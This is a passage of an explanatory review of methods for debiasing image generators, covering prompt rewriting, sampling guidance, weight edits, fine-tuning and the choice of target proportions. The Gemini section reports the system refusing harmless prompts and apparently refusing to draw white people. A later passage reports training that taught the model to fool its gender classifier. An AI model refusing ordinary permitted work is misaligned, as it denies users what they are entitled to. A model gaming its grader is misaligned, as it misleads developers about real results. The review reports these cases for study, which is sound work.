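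Removing information about race could even backfire in other settings. Vedula and colleagues cite research by Sun and colleagues suggesting that aligned models sometimes fail to represent race when a prompt is ambiguous, so their safeguards against stereotypes aren't triggered. That would help explain why GPT-4 pairs "black" with unpleasant words but avoids insulting Black people when a question names them. The hiring result shows that the edit works when a model uses race in a decision where it shouldn't, but not that the edit would be safe in a general-purpose assistant, which must use a patient's sex to interpret some medical tests and recognize racial stereotypes to avoid repeating them.

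## Can a trained image generator be debiased?

Researchers can bring the mix of people in a trained generator's pictures much closer to chosen proportions without retraining the model from scratch. The methods range from adding words to the prompt to changing the model's weights. For short prompts that name an occupation, several methods more than halve the gap between the shares of men and women in the pictures. The gains are often smaller on longer prompts. Somebody also has to choose the proportions.

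### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest method changes only the prompt, so it can be used even on products whose weights are secret. One version adds the same phrase to every prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". When Shen and colleagues tried this kind of wording on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between the shares of men and women fell only from 67 to 56 percentage points.

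A more exact version assigns each picture to a group before the model generates it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system in which the user chooses a target, such as equal shares or national statistics. GPT-4o then looks up the proportions, lists its sources, rates its confidence and rewrites the prompt once for each group. In one example for doctors, it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Of 100 pictures, 55 would come from a prompt for a white doctor, 20 from one for an Asian doctor, and so on. If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", the system spreads the prompts evenly over six skin tones.

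Nizam and Davis tested equal shares on headshots from Realistic Vision, a variant of Stable Diffusion. They measured skin tone because nobody can reliably tell a person's race from a picture. In ten high-status occupations, the two darkest of the six tones rose from under 2% of the pictures to 30%. In ten low-status occupations, the darkest tone fell from 34% to 18%.

Giving each picture its own prompt seems to matter. EntiGen, an earlier method that uses fixed wording, overcorrected on the same model, giving 78% of people in high-status occupations one of the two darkest skin tones, when equal shares would have been a third. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, much as they mention a mechanic's gender more often when the mechanic is a woman. A request for dark skin would then change the picture a lot, and a request for light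 skin very little. With separate prompts, the request for dark skin affects only the pictures meant to show it.

Rewriting prompts works only as well as the model follows them, and models often fail to follow prompts that contradict a strong stereotype. The added word can also introduce other stereotypes, such as women posing for the camera. Nizam and Davis did not test for such changes in clothing, setting or expression.

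### What went wrong with Gemini

Google's Gemini app is a well-known case of a correction that went too far. In February 2024, Google added a feature to the app that generated images of people using Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. Google turned the feature off on February 22, about three weeks after launch, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

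Google published its own account the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explains that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Somebody who asks for football players, for instance, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan blames two mistakes. The tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, which is why the historical scenes came out wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

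Raghavan does not say what the tuning consisted of. Google may have added words to users' prompts, trained the model further, or done both, so the episode is not firm evidence against any one method. It does show that every method has to recognize when a prompt leaves the choice open. *EquiSteer* (2026), a more recent method, aims to change the results for "a photo of a doctor" and leave those for "a photo of a male doctor" alone. By that rule, a prompt for a Viking would count as neutral because it names no race, and recognizing that it is not neutral requires knowledge of history.

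Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on, but Raghavan would not rule out more embarrassing pictures. Google later restored images of people. When Balestri tested a later Gemini model, the classifier labeled almost all the people it drew as white.

### Steering each step of the sampling

Fair Diffusion (Friedrich et al., 2023) adjusts pictures while the model generates them. The operator first lists the occupations that the model depicts with a gender skew. When a prompt names one of them, the system picks a gender at random in the chosen proportions. It then pushes the picture toward that gender and away from the other, much as classifier-free guidance pushes a picture toward the prompt. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the operator needs access to the sampling process, and occupations not on the list get no correction.

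Other teams have compared Fair Diffusion with their own methods and reached very different results. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, *LightFair* (2025) found that Fair Diffusion slightly widened the gender gap, from 73 to 79 points, and barely changed the racial gap.

Nizam and Davis scored how far the generated images were from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. On their scale, 0 is an exact match and 0.67 means that everyone falls in one group. Fair Diffusion improved the score from 0.122 to 0.009 for middle-status occupations but worsened it from 0.087 to 0.170 for low-status ones. The model already generated mostly darker skin for low-status occupations, and Fair Diffusion increased that skew.

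*FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The method reduced the gender gap from 89 to 35 points, but a standard score of image quality fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and each picture took six seconds longer to generate. This version adds instructions to the prompt and may behave differently from the original.

All three teams had an interest in showing that their own methods work better, and may have tuned a rival method less carefully. Still, the spread of results suggests that Fair Diffusion needs adjusting for each model and attribute. Changing the ordinary guidance weight or the number of steps also shifts the proportions, but less predictably.

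### Editing the weights that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the model once, before anyone enters a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, "cross-attention" layers connect the encoded prompt to the picture. Each contains matrices that turn the encoding $c$ of a word into signals for the image network. The method replaces such a matrix, $W_{old}$, with the matrix $W$ that minimizes

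$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{old}\,c_j\|^2.$$

The first sum covers the concepts to edit, such as "doctor". For each one, $v_i$ is the new output, such as the old output shifted toward "woman". The second sum covers the concepts to leave unchanged. A formula gives the best $W$ directly, so the edit needs no gradual training.

In the tests by Shen and colleagues, the edited model's pictures stayed close to the originals and remained about as skewed. The gender gap fell from 67 to 59 points when they edited for gender alone, but rose to 72 when they edited for gender and race together. They edited the 37 occupations that Gandikota and colleagues had used, then tested the model on their own list of 50. The result therefore measures how far an edit spreads to other occupations more than how well it works on the edited ones. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, *LightFair* reports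 that the method narrowed the race gap from 63 to 50 points but widened the gender gap from 85 to 90.

### Training toward target proportions

Shen and colleagues train the model on its own pictures, which lets them aim at proportions directly. For gender, one round of training works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 pictures from one prompt, which asks for a photo of the face of someone in a given occupation.
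2. A face detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is a woman's.
3. The method gives the faces target genders that match the chosen proportions and require the least change overall.
4. Training adjusts the model so that the classifier's answers move toward those targets, while penalties discourage other changes to the picture.

The third step assigns targets without forcing an exact split on every batch. The method draws many random sets of 24 targets at the chosen proportions and matches each set to the pictures so that the pictures need to change as little as possible. A picture keeps a target only if it gets that target in at least 80% of the sets. With equal shares, the ten most female-looking faces get the target "woman", the ten most male-looking get "man", and the four in between get no target. If a batch contains two women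 and 22 men, training pushes the model to turn eight of the men into women.

The penalties compare each new picture with the one the original model generates from the same noise. They are strict if the person already has the intended gender and looser, especially around the face, if the gender has to change. Another penalty keeps faces close to those in real photographs.

Training through the whole sampling process is difficult because each step depends on the one before. When Shen and colleagues computed the exact effect of each weight on the final picture, the values became so large and erratic that a trial run made no progress in 1,000 training rounds. They fixed this by treating each step as if it did not depend on the others. A full run of 10,000 rounds took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors.

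An adapter in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The table shows the difference between two groups' shares of the people generated, in percentage points, averaged over all pairs of groups. If everyone belonged to one group, the gap would be 100 for gender, 50 for the four racial categories and 25 for the eight combinations of gender and race.

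| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67 | 42 | 21 |
| Trained to balance gender | 23 | 44 | 20 |
| Trained to balance race | 74 | 12 | 14 |
| Trained to balance both | 16 | 9 | 6 |

Balancing race alone widened the gender gap. Balancing race and gender together lowered the share of people over about 40 from 20% to 15%, although age was not a target. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% older people, the model reached 24.8% and stayed balanced on gender and race. Developers can therefore correct this kind of side effect if they notice it.

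The gender gap depended little on which part of the model was trained. Training only five soft tokens left a gap of 24 points, compared with 23 for an adapter in the text encoder and 22 for one in the image network.

Training the text encoder and the image network together gave the smallest gap, at 17 points, but that figure is partly misleading because training the image network made the model better at fooling the classifier. Some faces that the classifier counted as one gender looked like the other to the lead author. Training the image network also made skin look less natural. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the prompt or the text encoder instead.

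Their preferred versions also have side effects. Some faces looked unnatural, some cartoons became noisier, and one picture of Snoop Dogg resembled him less. A version trained on occupations, sports and other descriptions at once seemed to draw more people with a mix of male and female features. When prompted for a painting of a woman, the model balanced for occupations drew more Asian women but no more Black or Indian women.

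### A cheaper change to the text encoder

*LightFair* also trains an adapter in the text encoder but needs no gender or race classifier. For each occupation, the model generates pictures of every group, and CLIP encodes them. Training then moves the encoding of the neutral prompt until it is equally far from the average encoding of each group's pictures. For example, if the encoding of "CEO" starts closer to the average for male CEOs, training moves it toward the midpoint between the male and female averages.

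On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the gender gap from 73 to 30 points and the race gap from 54 to 18. On version 2.1, the gender gap shrank about as much, from 85 to 33, but the race gap fell only from 63 to 40. *LightFair* reports a training burden a quarter that of competing methods. The pictures also matched their prompts slightly better according to CLIP, but this is weak evidence of quality because the training itself uses CLIP's distances.

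The original encoder still guides the first quarter of sampling, because switching to the new encoder earlier sometimes added irrelevant objects to the images. Switching much later left the gender gap about as large as before, apparently because the person's features had already formed.

### Steering newer generators

Recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 process the prompt and the picture together in one stack of layers, without the separate cross-attention layers that Unified Concept Editing changes. Chen and colleagues propose FairFlow, a method built for this design.

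They first looked for the layers that determine gender and race. They generated two images of the same occupation from the same noise, changing only the gender or race in the prompt. They then repeated the first run with one layer's output copied from the second run. If the picture became more like the second one, that layer helped to set the attribute. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev, and six stood out less sharply in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

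For each of these layers, FairFlow learns a vector $c$ that moves the picture toward a group, such as women. During the first 30% of sampling, it adds this vector to the layer's image features $h$ and scales the result back to its original length:

$$\tilde{h}=\frac{\|h\|}{\|h+\alpha c\|}\,(h+\alpha c)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. An operator controls the proportions by choosing how often to apply each group's vector, so the method resembles prompt rewriting but works inside the model. In the table, a balance score of 0 means everyone belongs to one group, and 1 means the groups have equal shares. The quality scores come from the gender test.

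| Model | Gender balance | Race balance | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.084 → 0.600 | 0.164 → 0.489 | 0.735 → 0.725 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.113 → 0.597 | 0.176 → 0.656 | 0.749 → 0.739 |

FairFlow added only 0.06 seconds per picture in Stable Diffusion 3. Image quality dropped more when it steered gender and race together, with the quality score falling from 0.749 to 0.670. Stronger steering made the loss of quality much worse.

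In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3, steering randomly chosen layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement in both gender and race that steering their selected layers did. The selected layers help but are not the only ones that matter, which is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that stereotypes depend on a few special layers.

Their results also bear on how much of the skew comes from the text encoder, because these models can partly undo a correction made to the text before generation. FairImagen, which neutralizes only the encoded prompt, raised the gender score to just 0.236 in FLUX.1-dev and 0.173 in Stable Diffusion 3. In Stable Diffusion 3, the internal version of a neutral prompt also drifted toward the stereotyped version as the picture formed. Steering only the picture reversed this drift.

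FairFlow and LightFair seem to conflict on when to correct bias. FairFlow applies its correction only near the start, on the assumption that attributes such as gender form early, while LightFair applies its correction later, on the assumption that they form late. The models remove noise on different schedules, so their timings are not directly comparable. According to both, a correction near the end would come too late.

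### Adjusting a whole batch at once

Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, correct the proportions during generation without training the generator. They generate a batch of faces, have a classifier estimate the proportions, and work backward to find small changes to each sampling step that would bring the batch closer to the target. They repeat this about ten times. The method minimizes

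$$D_{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p_{target})+\frac{\rho}{2}\int_0^T\|U_t\|^2\,dt,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated mix in the batch and $U_t$ stands for the changes at time $t$. The first term measures the distance from the target, and the second keeps the changes small.

Equal shares of four racial categories would have required 56% of the original diffusion model's faces to change category, compared with 2.8% after the correction. The method also worked for uneven targets, such as 4:3:2:1. For 24 combinations of age, gender and race, the share of faces that would have had to change category fell from 57% to 11%. Image quality did not fall by the standard measure.

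These models generate faces without a prompt, so the experiment does not show that the method can balance images of engineers while keeping them recognizable as engineers. Ten rounds also take roughly 30 to 40 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, according to Luan and colleagues' formula. The method needs a batch of at least about 20 faces to estimate the proportions, so it does not suit a user who wants one picture.

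One of the fairness scores uses the same classifier that steers the faces. For race, that classifier was trained on labels from another classifier. If both make the same mistake, the faces can have the intended mix according to both classifiers even though a person would see a different mix.

### What the scores leave out

The table puts the gender results for the three main methods on roughly the same scale, but chance complicates the comparison. Even a model that draws men and women with equal probability will rarely produce an exact split in a small sample. The last column shows the average gap that chance alone would leave if researchers scored each occupation separately.

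| Method and model | Gender gap before | After | Pictures per occupation | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67 | 23 | 60 | 10 |
| *LightFair*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 73 | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| *LightFair*, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 85 | 33 | 100 | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | 92 | 40 | 6 | 31 |
| Chen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 89 | 40 | 6 | 31 |

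FairFlow has the largest remaining gap, but with only six pictures per occupation, chance alone may prevent any method from scoring much better. If Chen and colleagues instead pooled all occupations, chance would matter little, but an excess of men among engineers could cancel out an excess of women among nurses. The remaining gaps for the other two methods are too large to be mostly due to chance.

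Longer and more varied prompts are a harder test. Shen and colleagues' model reduced the race gap from 42 to 9 points on the standard prompts, but only from 39 to 30 on 40 captions from real training data, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." On 30 similar captions, *LightFair* reduced the gender gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 61 to 48. Chen and colleagues report that FairFlow still improved the balance in 50 complex scenes written by another AI model.

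Pictures of several people raise a further problem, because a method can balance a set of pictures while making everyone within each picture alike. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that a method that applied the same adjustment to a whole picture of four nurses gave them all the same demographic. The paper's own method steers each person separately, but takes 1.6 to 2.2 times as long as ordinary generation. Shen and colleagues' method did better on pictures of several people without any special treatment for them. In pictures of three people, it reduced the gender gap across all faces from 42 to 16 points.

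These results are more trustworthy when the classifier used for grading was not also used in training. Shen and colleagues used separate classifiers for the two, and Chen and colleagues graded FairFlow with DeepFace, which was not used to train it. But neither precaution can reveal a stereotype outside the chosen categories, such as a tendency to show men working and women posing. Shen and colleagues also point out that their method would not stop the prompt "appetizing food" from producing mostly Western dishes.

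### Which proportions to aim for

Equal shares have the simplest justification. The word "engineer" gives no reason to draw a man rather than a woman, and an even split doesn't turn the results of past discrimination into a standard. Equal shares also work where statistics would be a poor guide. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis rejected arrest records as a target because arrests partly reflect how the police operate, and used equal shares of skin tones instead. The main weakness is that the result depends on how the groups are defined.

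The best argument for workforce shares is that they describe the world as it is. An even split of men and women would misrepresent the profession in an article about the shortage of women in engineering. Published statistics also let outsiders check the mix, which a developer might otherwise choose freely. But the figures vary by country, year and job category, and small groups can be missing from a small set of images. If 5.8% of doctors are Black, as in the example from GPT-4o, a set of four pictures will include no Black doctor about 79% of the time.

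Historical accuracy matters most when the prompt determines who belongs in the picture. Raghavan argues that people who ask for a particular cultural or historical setting should get an accurate result. An image of racially diverse Nazi soldiers is false and obscures the racism of the regime they served. Accuracy does not always mean showing more men or white people. The six programmers of the ENIAC were women, and an even gender split would show three of them as men.

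Google's stated policy resolves part of this conflict by putting accuracy first for specific prompts and showing a range of people for general ones. It leaves open whether that range should match workforce shares or represent groups equally. It also requires the system to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which Gemini failed to do.

Better methods will not settle which target to choose either, because current methods already support many targets. Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target and record it so that others can check the pictures against it. They acknowledge that a user could set a target that excludes a group. Many people who type "an engineer" will never set a target, so the developer still has to choose a default.
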